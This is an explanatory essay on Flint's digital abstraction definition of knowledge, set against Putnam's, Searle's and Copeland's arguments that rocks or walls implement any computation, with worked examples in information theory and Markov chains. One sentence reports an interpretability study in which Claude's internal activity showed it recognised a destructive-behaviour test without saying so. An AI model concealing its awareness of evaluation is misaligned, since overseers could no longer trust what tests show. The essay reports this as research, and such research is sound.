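# Trivial implementation arguments and the digital abstraction definition of knowledge

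## What would it take to find knowledge in a physical system?

Trivial implementation arguments are arguments in the philosophy of computation that almost any physical object, even a rock or a wall, carries out almost any computation if someone groups and labels its states in a suitable way. The digital abstraction definition of knowledge is a more recent proposal from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Under this definition, knowledge is found at a level of description, such as the ones and zeros in a computer's memory, where changes can be predicted without lower-level details. If the philosophical arguments are sound, such levels are everywhere, which is a serious problem for the definition.

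The definition grew out of a challenge by the alignment researcher Alex Flint. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Flint imagines a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. Someone points to one region of the container and says that knowledge is accumulating there. The challenge is to explain what this means at the level of physics and how anyone could test it. A harder version uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The tester does not know how the supposed knowledge is encoded, where an agent might end and its environment begin, or what mechanism might be doing the computing. In the barest version, there is only a list of numbers that changes step by step, and a claim that knowledge is accumulating in some of them.

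Flint requires an answer in physical terms that does not take "agent" or "computer" as a basic notion, though it may define either along the way. The answer should also cover every entity that steers the future toward a goal. A test that is too impractical to run would still count.

People who train AI systems ask this because a neural network, the trained program inside a modern AI system, may hold information that does not appear in its answers. Questioning the network does not settle the matter, because a wrong answer looks the same from outside whether the model is concealing the right one or never had it (Dingeto, *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, 2026). In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic researchers translated the internal activity of their model Claude into text during a test of destructive behavior in coding. In 16% of cases, the text contained signs that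 Claude had recognized it was being tested, although Claude never said so.

Under one definition that Flint considers, knowledge accumulates when an entity's actions become more finely tuned to its surroundings. He rejects this behavioral definition using the example of a ship that sinks after its crew maps a coastline but before anyone uses the map. One reader replied that the crew had simply acquired information and then lost it, which did not seem problematic. Flint answered that he would worry about a robot vacuum cleaner with an unexpected model of human psychology whether or not the vacuum ever acted on it.

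Researchers who study language models usually make the problem easier by choosing a task first. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) starts from pairs of answers to a question, one correct and one plausible but wrong. It defines a model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which a chosen scoring method puts the correct answer higher. For example, if the question is the capital of France and the scores put Paris above London and Rome but below Lyon, the model gets 2/3. This definition is workable, but it needs a question, a list of candidate answers and a way to read off the scores, and Flint's container provides none of these.

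### States, automata and implementation

Without reference to a task, we can describe a system by its state and the rule for how that state changes. For example, a dial might have four positions, 0 to 3, and click forward once a second, going from 3 back to 0. At this level of detail, its state is its current position, and its rule sends each position to the next. A full description of a real dial would also include its temperature, its scratches, and the location of every atom. The complete physical state of a system at one moment is its *low-level configuration*.

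A *finite automaton* is an abstract machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Some automata take inputs. To specify one that doesn't, we only need to list its states and the state that must follow each, as Chalmers (1996) explains in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an example with two states, A and B. A leads to B and B leads to A, so the machine alternates between them indefinitely. The specification does not determine what the machine is made of or whether it exists.

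A physical system *implements* an abstract computation when it carries out that computation. The dial implements Putnam's machine if positions 0 and 2 stand for A and positions 1 and 3 stand for B. Each click then moves the dial from an A position to a B position or back again, as the machine's rule requires.

The *simple mapping account* generalizes from cases like this. A system implements a computation whenever some mapping matches the system's actual states to the computation's states in the right order. Write x(t) for the low-level configuration at step t, F for the automaton's rule, and f for the mapping. The condition is that at every step of the run

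f(x(t+1)) = F(f(x(t))).

Letting the physical system change state and then translating the new state gives the same result as translating first and then applying the automaton's rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces the account to papers that Putnam published in the 1960s.

Physics usually gives a system uncountably many states, but the automaton may have only two, so the usual remedy is to group physical states before mapping them. In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel (2024) makes this step part of the account of implementation, first sorting the microscopic states into types and then mapping the types to the automaton's states. A *grouping* is a rule that assigns every low-level configuration to one *high-level configuration*, such as "the dial is at an even position". Flint's definition of knowledge also depends on groupings, so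 a dispute about implementation bears on it.

The simple mapping account allows any grouping of states, and it depends only on the states the system actually passes through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 stand for A, and T+1 and T+3 stand for B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B. On this account, it therefore implements Putnam's machine during those hours, just as the dial does.

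The definition includes the rock as well as the dial, which seems wrong to most people. The dial alternates because of how it is built, whereas the rock warms because the sun is shining on it, and in the evening the same rock at temperature T might cool instead. But the definition doesn't consider how a system is built or how it would behave in other circumstances. Anyone who wants to exclude the rock has to add a condition and show that it does not also exclude real computers.

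### Mutual information

Implementation connects a system to an abstract machine, but knowledge must also connect it to the world. A 1 in a memory cell is not knowledge unless it is related to something outside the system. The standard measure of this connection is *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It comes from information theory, which goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948).

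The calculation starts from entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. The mutual information between X and Y is then

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair taken together. When X and Y are unrelated, the pair is exactly as uncertain as its two members added up, and the mutual information is zero. Any connection between them makes the pair less uncertain than that, and the formula measures the difference.

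Suppose a lamp is on or off with equal probability, and a sensor reads 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. The lamp has one bit of entropy and so does the sensor. The pair has two possible states, on with 1 and off with 0, so it also has one bit. The mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the sensor breaks and reads 0 or 1 at random, the pair has four equally likely states and two bits of entropy, and the mutual information falls to zero. A sensor that is wrong one time in ten has about 0.53 bits of mutual information with the lamp.

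Mutual information does not depend on what code a record uses. A sensor with its wires crossed, which always reads 0 for on and 1 for off, still scores a full bit. This is a large advantage for Flint's purposes. The first definition in his sequence of essays, *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), held that knowledge accumulates in a region as the region comes to resemble its surroundings. That definition works for a paper map but fails for a map in computer memory, which does not look like the coastline it records. A tester using mutual information does not need to find a resemblance or know the code.

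The tester needs a range of cases, because mutual information is a property of probability distributions and a single snapshot of the container does not have one. To apply the measure, the tester would have to set up or simulate the container many times, with some object in a different place on each run. If a computer in the container finds the object with a camera and stores its location, the computer's state will vary with the object's location from run to run. The tester can detect this by measuring the mutual information between the two, even without knowing that the computer is a computer.

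### The rock that light has marked

Things that know nothing also pass this test. Light from the object reaches the computer's case as well as the camera, and which electrons it disturbs in the plastic depends on where the object is. Over enough runs, the case therefore also has mutual information with the object's location. Flint gives the example of a rock orbiting the Earth. Light reflected from the planet keeps altering the rock's surface at the subatomic scale, so the rock accumulates enormous mutual information with human affairs. Yet nobody would say that the rock knows about human affairs, or be able to extract the information from it.

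Even very noisy marks can together carry a lot of information. Suppose a single mark on the rock depends on whether the lamp is on, but random disturbances flip it 40% of the time. That mark carries only about 0.03 bits about the lamp. But given a thousand such marks, each disturbed independently, the majority is wrong less than once in a billion times, so together they carry nearly the whole bit. A rock in daylight receives far more than a thousand photons. How much of the record survives the jostling of warm atoms depends on the rock, and in some cases it may be very little. But nothing in the definition of mutual information guarantees that loss, and a definition of knowledge should not have to rely on it.

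Mutual information also handles self-knowledge badly. The mutual information between any variable and itself equals its entropy, so a rock counts as a perfect record of its own state. A computer that examines its own processor under a microscope and draws a circuit diagram gains no knowledge by this measure, because its mutual information with itself was already at the maximum.

Some people accept these results. In the comments under Flint's essay, a reader called duck_master argued that the rock has knowledge of human affairs when considered as a quantum object, but not when considered as an ordinary visible object. Another reader asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. The answer was that knowledge of a particular fact can be absent, though knowledge as a whole cannot. Flint replied that a skilled examiner might well recover information about human affairs from the rock, but that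 he wanted to know what an AI system knows in a sense connected with its capacity to act. He was less bothered by a vacuum cleaner that stored videos of people than by one that had worked out an understanding of them, even if the videos contained all the raw material.

In that defense, duck_master in effect concedes that whether the rock knows anything depends on how finely one describes it. A coarse description of the rock, by shape and color, leaves out its subatomic record of human affairs. The computer's memory keeps its record under such a description, because a cell that holds a 1 still holds a 1 when a few electrons shift. The result of testing a region of the container therefore depends largely on the description chosen, and the tester needs some principle for choosing it.

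One such principle is to fix the observer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) do this for language models in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They replace plain mutual information with "usable information", which counts only what an observer with limited computing power can extract. They prefer this measure because it is not vacuous for deterministic networks. Their observer is a linear classifier, which is about the simplest kind of pattern-reader. This rules out the rock, since no linear classifier will recover human affairs from scattered electrons. But it also puts an observer into the definition, and Flint wanted a criterion that refers to the physical system alone.

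His own proposal instead fixes the level of description. Mutual information with the world counts as knowledge only when it is in a *digital abstraction layer*, a grouping under which the current high-level configuration is enough to predict the next one. The bits in a computer's memory form such a layer, but on this view stray marks on a rock do not.

Another commenter, Chris_Leong, doubted that any definition of this kind could work, arguing that a collection of particles represents something only within an interpretive frame that someone brings to it. Flint agreed at least that knowledge is relative to a goal, but asked whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artifact inscribed with deep facts about the universe and made so that any intelligent species could decode it.

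Kersten (2026), reviewing Neal G. Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation*, observes that the idea that a laptop computes and a bucket of water does not is intuitive but harder to justify than one might expect. Philosophers have tried to restrict the permissible mappings by appeal to causes, counterfactuals, mechanisms and representation, among other things, but Curtis-Trudel judges that none of these proposals has clearly won.

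Flint's definition requires the computer's memory to have a privileged level of description that the rock lacks. According to the triviality arguments, one can find such a level in the rock too by grouping its states freely enough.

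## How does the digital abstraction definition of knowledge work?

Flint gives the definition in *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* (2021). The first step is to find a digital abstraction layer, in which the present high-level configuration is enough to predict the next. The second is to measure the mutual information between the layer's high-level configurations in a region and the low-level configurations of the whole system. This mutual information is the knowledge in that region.

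Flint states the first step in words, but it translates directly into an equation. Let x be a low-level configuration, T the physical rule that turns each configuration into the next, and g the grouping. Then g is a digital abstraction layer if there is a high-level rule F such that

g(T(x)) = F(g(x)) for every x.

This is the equation of the simple mapping account, except that it must hold for every configuration the system could be in, not only those it passes through on one run. Flint doesn't state this requirement, but his talk of prediction implies it. Someone who knows only the group can't tell which of its configurations the system is in, so the prediction has to be right for all of them.

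We can therefore test a grouping without guessing F first. If two configurations share a group, their successors must also share a group. A single pair that breaks this condition shows that no F exists.

A computer with a camera fails the test as it stands, because what it stores next depends on what the camera sees. The rule needs a place for inputs. If u is the physical input during a step and h is a grouping of inputs, the condition becomes

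g(T(x, u)) = F(g(x), h(u)) for every x and u.

For the camera, u could be the exact pattern of incoming light and h(u) the resulting pixel values. Two patterns with the same pixel values must then have the same effect on the computer's bits. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) define *computational closure* for automata in this way. Grouping both the states and the inputs must produce another automaton with a definite next state.

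### A memory cell with ten charge levels

Suppose a memory cell holds one of ten levels of charge, numbered 0 to 9. At each step, a charge at levels 0 to 4 moves one level toward 2, and a charge at levels 5 to 9 moves one level toward 7. A charge already at 2 or 7 stays there.

| Level now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
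| Next level | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

We can call levels 0 to 4 "low" and levels 5 to 9 "high". Every low level leads to a low level and every high level to a high one, so the equation holds with an F that leaves "low" and "high" unchanged. Grouping the levels into odd and even does not work. Levels 0 and 2 are both even, but 0 goes to 1 while 2 stays at 2, so we can't tell from a level being even whether the next one will be.

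There are 511 ways to sort ten levels into two groups, and only 16 of them satisfy the equation. One is low/high, and each of the other 15 separates one or more of the levels 0, 4, 5 and 9 from all the other levels. No level ever moves to any of those four, so after one step the cell is in the larger group and stays there. These 15 groupings are predictable but can't store anything, so low/high is the only two-way grouping that can hold a bit.

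In any deterministic system, the equation also holds if all configurations go into a single group, or if each has its own group. The single group carries no information, while separate groups distinguish configurations by every detail, including stray marks on the rock. The fact that the equation allows both groupings suggests a problem with the definition.

The earlier lamp, which is on or off with equal probability, illustrates the second step. A sensor sets the cell to 8 if the lamp is on and to 1 if it is off. The cell then settles at 7 or 2, so the low/high grouping has one bit of mutual information with the lamp. If there is instead no sensor, and the cell stays at 2 unless stray light from the lamp raises it to 3, the exact charge level still has one bit of information about the lamp, and so does the odd/even grouping. But 2 and 3 are both low, so the low/high grouping has no information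 about the lamp, and at that level the cell has no knowledge of the lamp under this definition. One step later the charge returns to 2, and the exact level no longer has any information about the lamp either.

### How engineers make a layer

Real circuits need something like the pull toward 2 and 7. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) explains why with a picture whose brightness at each point is encoded as a voltage between 0 and 1 volt. The picture passes through a chain of circuits that copy or invert it and should come out unchanged, but it comes out blurred because each circuit adds a small error. Later circuits can't remove the error, since a slightly wrong voltage is a valid voltage for a slightly different picture.

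Digital design uses voltages to represent only 0 and 1, not the values in between. A circuit could use one threshold, reading any voltage below it as 0 and any voltage above it as 1, but it would need expensive, precise parts to tell which side a voltage very close to the threshold is on. A better method uses two thresholds with a forbidden zone between them, where a circuit may behave in any way. Even then, a circuit might send a 0 just below the lower threshold, and a little noise on the wire would push it into the forbidden zone.

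Digital circuits tolerate noise by holding outputs to a stricter standard than inputs. In the lecture's example of an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, a circuit must send a 0 at 0.5 volts or less but accept anything up to 1 volt as a 0. It must send a 1 at 3.5 volts or more but accept anything from 3 volts upward as a 1. The half-volt gaps between the output and input limits are the *noise margins*. If a 0 leaves one gate at 0.5 volts and picks up 0.4 volts of noise, the next inverter still reads it as a 0 and sends a 1 at 3.5 volts or more, so the noise isn't passed on.

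This requires a component whose output changes faster than its input over part of the range, because the output has to fall by at least 3 volts as the input rises from 1 to 3 volts. Resistors, capacitors and inductors can't do this on their own. The predictability of a computer's bits therefore depends on what its components physically do, and no relabeling of the blurred picture's voltages would have removed its errors.

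The equation also can't hold for every x in a real chip, because an input of 2 volts falls in the forbidden zone and belongs to no group. Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, requires it to hold only within a stated range of physical states, and adds conditions similar to the engineers'. The groups must be further apart than twice the uncertainty in the physical state, and the system must still reach the right group with high probability under noise. Dehghani's test case is a droplet bouncing on a vibrating bath, where the waves it makes keep a fading trace of its path and steer its later movement. The bath has a memory, but Dehghani does not class it as a symbolic computer because experiments have not demonstrated separate groups of wave patterns with a reliable rule for moving between them.

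### Flint's examples

Computer memory is Flint's first example of a layer. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in vastly many ways, but a programmer cares only whether the cell is high or low. The layer consists of all the memory cells and processor registers together, because what happens to one cell depends on the program. Anyone who knows all the bits knows which instruction comes next and what it will do, without knowing where the electrons are.

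The second example is the genome. A small collection of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen atoms can form any of the four DNA bases (adenine, cytosine, guanine or thymine). Flint groups together all the physical variants of each base and ignores arrangements that form none of them, which leaves two bits per base. The grouping is clear, but Flint doesn't say what F would be. The natural candidate is a rule that a base stays the same from one moment to the next and that copying preserves it. Mutations occasionally break this rule, so the genome is only approximately a layer.

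His third example is a pattern in Conway's Game of Life that simulates the Game of Life. Each large cell is a region of many thousands of small cells, with machinery between the regions to carry signals. If g assigns each board to the pattern of large cells that it displays, then F is simply the rule of Life again. The large cells change only after many small steps, so the equation must compare n physical steps with one high-level step:

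g(Tⁿ(x)) = F(g(x)).

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, use this form of the equation to search for layers in rows of cells that follow a fixed rule. Under rule 128, for example, a cell is on at the next step only if it and both its neighbors are on now. Suppose the cells are grouped in pairs, and a pair counts as on if both its cells are on. After two steps, a pair is on exactly when it and both neighboring pairs were on at the start, which is rule 128 again at twice the scale. They argue that the chance of finding some coarse description of this kind approaches 1 as the groups get larger.

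Flint also gives a grouping that fails in the Game of Life. It groups boards only by whether each row has an even or odd number of live cells. A 2×2 square of live cells on an otherwise empty board has an even number in every row, and it never changes. Moving the top half of the square one place to the right keeps every row even, but after one step the two occupied rows of this new board have three live cells each. The two boards start in the same group and end up in different ones, so no F exists.

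Whether a grouping is a layer depends on the physics as well as on the grouping. Parity works, for example, under rule 150, which Rosas and colleagues analyze for cells in a ring. Each new cell is 1 if the sum of the old cell and its two neighbors is odd, and 0 otherwise. Each old cell contributes to three sums, so the parity of the whole ring never changes, and a grouping by parity satisfies the equation.

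According to Flint, the definition includes knowledge of the ancestral environment in the genome, knowledge that a computer records, and knowledge in the connections between brain cells. It is supposed to exclude the marks that stray light leaves on a rock or a computer's case. Flint also thought the definition could explain self-knowledge, but withdrew that claim after a reader found a flaw. Even before that, he was worried about a computer that merely records everything its camera sees.

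Flint relies on the observation that most groupings are not predictive, and doesn't argue directly that a rock has no suitable layer of its own.

### How rare are such layers?

Mathematicians have long studied the same condition in systems that move at random. In a *Markov chain*, the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. A chain is *lumpable* under a grouping if the groups also form a Markov chain. The standard test, given in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016), is that all the states in a group must have the same total probability of moving to any given group. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) explains that, by the Kemeny–Snell theorem, a chain that passes this test is lumpable however the system starts out. In a deterministic system these probabilities are all 0 or 1, and the test becomes Flint's condition.

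In the Ehrenfest model of a gas, for example, molecules sit in two connected chambers, and at each step one molecule, picked at random, may switch sides. With 40 molecules there are about a trillion possible arrangements. But the chance that the left chamber loses a molecule depends only on how many it contains, so 41 groups of arrangements, one for each possible number from 0 to 40, are enough to predict how that number will change.

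Such cases are rare in the sense that, for any given grouping, the lumpable chains form a null set, according to *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022). Roughly, if we chose the transition probabilities at random, the probability of getting a lumpable chain would be zero. This supports Flint's remark that most groupings don't work. But a triviality argument needs only one grouping that works, and the result leaves open how hard it is to find a layer in a given system when we may try every grouping.

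Rosas and colleagues compare self-contained levels to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. They call a level *informationally closed* if its own history predicts its future as well as a full microscopic history does. The review *Emergence* (2025) explains in plain language that a level is *causally closed* if someone can control it without any lower-level information. Rosas and colleagues prove that these two conditions are equivalent and that, for groupings of present states, both imply computational closure.

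The reverse is not true. Suppose states 1 and 2 form group A, and 3 and 4 form group B. From 1 or 3 the system moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from 2 or 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of groups looks like tosses of a fair coin. The simplest machine that describes it has a single state, and the level counts as computationally closed. Yet anyone who knows the exact state can predict the next group with certainty. Flint's condition excludes this grouping because 1 and 2 are in the same group but lead to different groups.

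In another respect, Flint's condition is stricter than informational closure. Suppose a system cycles through states a, b, c and d, and we group a and b into A, and c and d into B. The system then repeats the sequence A, A, B, B. The two most recent groups always determine the next one, so the level is informationally closed. But the level isn't a digital abstraction layer in Flint's sense, because the current group alone doesn't determine the next one.

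*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) shows that symmetries can produce closed levels. If a set of transformations leaves a system's dynamics unchanged, grouping the states that those transformations turn into one another gives a closed level. To test this, Rosas trained networks of 400 simple units to recall the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Groupings based on these symmetries predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size did.

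The memory cell also has a symmetry, which swaps each level with 9 minus that level. Pairing 0 with 9, 1 with 8 and so on satisfies the equation but erases the difference between low and high. No symmetry of the cell could produce the low/high grouping, because it would have to map level 2, which stays put, to levels that move. Symmetry therefore explains some layers, but not the low/high grouping that makes this cell useful as a memory.

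Exact closure is also too strict a requirement for many real systems. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) measures how far a grouping falls short with a "closure defect", the largest distance between g(T(x)) and F(g(x)) over the states under consideration. A grouping is approximately closed if its defect is within a set tolerance. A genome with rare mutations could still qualify if the distance is measured between probabilities. For neural networks, *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) gives conditions under which a small set of summary quantities is enough to predict exactly how those quantities change during training, and suggests approximate models for cases where exact closure is unavailable. But approximate closure depends on an outside choice, because someone has to set the tolerance.

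## Why have philosophers argued that a rock or a wall implements every computation?

Someone looking for a digital abstraction layer may try any grouping of low-level configurations. Philosophers discovered how much this freedom allows while arguing about the mind. Many of them held that the mind relates to the brain roughly as a program relates to a computer, so a human, a Martian and a robot could share a thought by implementing the same program. Philosophers who made triviality arguments considered what else would implement that program.

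The earliest of these arguments comes from the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss, who raised it in the 1970s. A pail of water stands in the sun, and the heat keeps its molecules in constant motion. As Shagrir reports the example in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), the pail implements the functional organization of a human being if its states are categorized in a suitable way. Functional organization is the pattern of causes and effects that connects a system's inputs, inner states and outputs.

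The water molecules in Hinckfuss's example might fall into the right pattern for a second or two by astonishing luck. Someone who thinks that minds are programs could accept that possibility, much as physicists accept that all the air in a room might by chance gather in one corner. The example threatens this view more if someone can always sort the water's states so that they follow the human program, since then no luck is needed. Hinckfuss's example doesn't include a method for sorting them, so it gives a reason for suspicion but not a proof.

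### Searle's wall

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle said that the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, a popular word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would implement any program, including any that the brain implements.

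Searle starts from a point that defenders of the computer model of the mind were proud of, that a computer can be made of almost anything. One of them described logic gates built from cats, mice and cheese, and another imagined a computer made of pigeons trained to peck. Searle compares this with a carburetor, which can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect. A computer only needs states that we can treat as 0s and 1s, and we can treat any object's states that way. So if an object computes just by having 0s and 1s assigned to its states, everything is a digital computer.

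Searle also concludes that observers assign syntax (the formal symbols and the rules for changing them) to physics, and that nobody could discover it there. He considers this the more important conclusion. He concedes that a tighter definition of computation would probably exclude the wall, but thinks observers would still be assigning the syntax.

Searle asserts that a wall contains the right pattern to implement WordStar, but he does not show how to find it. Although anyone can label some parts of a wall 0 and others 1, it does not follow that the labels will change in the order WordStar requires.

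Searle's wording also changed. In 1990, he said that for any program there is *some* sufficiently complex object that implements it under some description. Someone who believes that only computers compute could agree with that. In his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, as quoted by Shagrir, the claim covers any program and *any* sufficiently complex object. The wall example depends on this stronger claim.

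The philosopher Jack Copeland gave a proof in 1996, although he rejects the idea of implementation behind it. As Shagrir explains, Copeland considers an object and a labeling scheme that assigns parts of the object to parts of a machine. The object implements an algorithm, in Searle's sense, if some labeling scheme makes the whole specification of the machine and its algorithm true of the object. Copeland proves that such a scheme exists for any object with enough distinguishable parts, if the machine's registers, or memory cells, may occupy different parts of the object at different times.

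A small example shows why this proviso is so powerful. Suppose a program copies the first of its two registers into the second, so that they hold 1 and 0 before the step and 1 and 1 after it. We count a molecule moving left as 0 and one moving right as 1. Before the step, we pick a molecule moving right as the first register and one moving left as the second. After the step, we pick two molecules moving right. A wall will always have suitable molecules, whatever the program does next.

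Schweizer (2019) notes in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* that Copeland saw his proof as essentially a variant of an objection the mathematician Max Newman made to Bertrand Russell in 1928. Newman argued that if we say only that some things have a certain structure, we say little more than how many things there are, because with enough of them we can always choose relations between them that produce the structure.

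### Putnam's theorem

Putnam's argument labels the whole object at once, so it does not need registers that move around a wall. He presents it in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) as a theorem that every ordinary open system realizes every abstract finite automaton. "Realizes" is his word for implements, and an open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock.

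Putnam's proof relies on two physical principles. The first, the Principle of Continuity, is that electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous. The second, the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, is that an ordinary system is in a different low-level configuration at every different time. Putnam argues that this holds because radiation from some natural clock reaches every such system. A rock may look the same at 12:00 and at 12:05, but its exact physical state will have changed. Chalmers doubts that this is always true, since signals from several sources might cancel out, but he adds that the theorem would still be strong if it applied only to systems that never repeat a state.

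Putnam follows a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The group s1 contains all the low-level configurations that the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01. The group s2 contains those for the next minute, and so on up to s7. The rock never repeats a configuration, so no configuration belongs to two groups.

The earlier automaton alternates between A and B, so over seven minutes it should go through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Putnam defines A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B as "s2 or s4 or s6".

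| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical state of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The automaton's state changes from A to B when the rock passes from s1 to s2, from s3 to s4 and from s5 to s6. It changes from B to A when the rock passes from s2 to s3, from s4 to s5 and from s6 to s7. All six transitions follow the rule, so on the simple mapping account the rock implements the automaton from 12:00 to 12:07.

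The same method works for any automaton without inputs. Let F be its rule and q1 its starting state, and let q2 = F(q1), q3 = F(q2) and so on. The mapping f assigns every configuration in s1 to q1, every configuration in s2 to q2, and so on. If the rock is in group number i during one minute, it is in group number i + 1 a minute later, so

f(x one minute later) = q(i+1) = F(q(i)) = F(f(x now)).

This is the condition of the simple mapping account. Suppose an automaton cycles through three states, A, B and C. We define A as "s1 or s4 or s7", B as "s2 or s5" and C as "s3 or s6". The rock then implements this automaton during the same seven minutes as Putnam's. For a longer run, we can cut the seven minutes into as many slices as we need.

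The dial with four positions shows why Putnam needs a system that never repeats a state. If we describe the dial only by its position, it goes through 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2. To match A, B, C, A, B, C, A, position 0 would have to count as A at the first step and B at the fifth, but one configuration can't belong to two groups. The conflict disappears if we use the dial's complete physical state. The dial will be a little warmer or more worn when it returns to position 0, so we can put the two states in different groups.

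Putnam uses clock times only to specify which configurations belong to state A. That group is then fixed, and each configuration in it would count as A whenever it occurred. Chalmers explains that some critics have misread Putnam on this point by complaining that his states change their meaning over time.

The construction requires only that the rock keeps changing. Two labels over seven minutes allow 128 sequences, and we can label the rock's states to follow any of them. One is A, A, B, A, B, B, A, which no two-state automaton without inputs could produce, because A is followed first by A and then by B.

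Putnam also wants to show that being in A causes the rock to go into B, and he uses the Principle of Continuity to do this. He imagines a "mathematically omniscient being" who learns that the rock is in A at a certain moment and learns the conditions at its boundary. Putnam argues that the being can work out from continuity exactly which configuration the rock is in. If it also knows the later boundary conditions and the laws of nature, it can work out how the rock will go into B. Chalmers objects that the being isn't entitled to information about later conditions.

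### Inputs, outputs and behaviorism

A word processor responds to its user, so a theorem about automata without inputs doesn't obviously apply to it. Bishop's *Dancing with Pixies* partly addresses this problem using a machine that Alan Turing described. A wheel turns through a third of a circle every second unless a brake holds it still, and a lamp lights when the wheel is in its third position. If we don't know how the brake will be set, the wheel could go through many different sequences of positions. Once we fix the setting for every second, only one sequence remains, and Putnam's method can match it as easily as the sequence A, B, A, B. The method can also match an hour of WordStar if we have a record of every keystroke.

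Bishop therefore defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system implements the *trace* of a given program running on a given input. A trace is the sequence of states in one particular run.

Putnam saw that his proof does not immediately extend to automata with inputs and outputs. If "input 1" is an abstract label, we can assign it to states of the rock like any other label, and nearly every object still implements every automaton. But if inputs and outputs must be physical events, such as light reaching an eye and a hand moving, the rock doesn't qualify because it has no eyes or hands.

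Putnam has a weaker result for objects with the right physical inputs and outputs. Such an object implements every automaton that would produce the same outputs from the same inputs, whatever happens inside the object.

Turing's wheel can illustrate this. Suppose a sealed box has a brake lever and a lamp, and we set the brake to off, off, on and off over four seconds. The box could contain the wheel with three positions, or a wheel with six positions that turns a sixth of a circle every second and lights the lamp at positions 3 and 6. Either wheel lights the lamp at every third position, so the two mechanisms always behave alike.

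| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamp | off | off | on | on | off |
| Physical state inside the box | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
| Position of a three-position wheel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Position of a six-position wheel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

We would normally open the box and count the positions. But if any mapping is allowed, the count doesn't matter, because we can group s1 with s5 to get the three-position wheel or keep them apart to get the six-position wheel. We group s3 with s4 in both cases. The box then implements both automata during this run, even if it contains no wheel.

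This is a serious problem for functionalism, the view that mental states depend on functional organization. Functionalism was supposed to avoid an objection to behaviorism, the view that having a mental state is being disposed to behave in certain ways. The objection is that two creatures could behave alike and still have different minds, for example if one reasons its way to its answers and the other looks them up in an enormous table. Functionalism could explain the difference, because the two creatures get from inputs to outputs in different ways. But if each of them implements every process that could produce its behavior, there is no difference in organization to explain the difference in their minds. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, quotes Putnam's conclusion that functionalism, "if it were correct, would imply behaviorism".

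### How much the arguments prove

Hinckfuss's pail example establishes the least, since nobody has to accept that the required grouping exists until someone constructs it. Searle's claim about the wall is the broadest, because it covers any program, but its support comes from Copeland's proof, which covers algorithms for register machines and requires an object with enough parts. The registers in the proof can also move about, unlike those of a real computer, so someone could reject the claim about the wall by insisting that a register stay in one place.

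This requirement would not exclude Putnam's rock, because Putnam's mapping does not use the rock's parts. Of the trivial implementation arguments, his theorem has the most explicit proof and the narrowest scope. It shows that for any automaton without inputs and any system that never repeats a configuration, the system's configurations can be grouped so that its actual states follow the automaton's rule for a chosen period. If the inputs and outputs are physically specified, the theorem applies only to objects that already produce the right outputs for those inputs.

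Implementing a whole program requires much more than following one run of it. Suppose WordStar runs on a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, which is 524,288 bits. The memory alone has 2^524,288 possible states. If the computer takes a million steps a second, it goes through at most 3.6 billion of them in an hour, which is fewer than 2^32. Putnam's mapping matches these to states of the rock and leaves all the others without a match, so it doesn't specify what the rock would have done if the user had pressed a different key. The simple mapping account doesn't require a mapping to cover such cases, but Flint's condition for a digital abstraction layer does.

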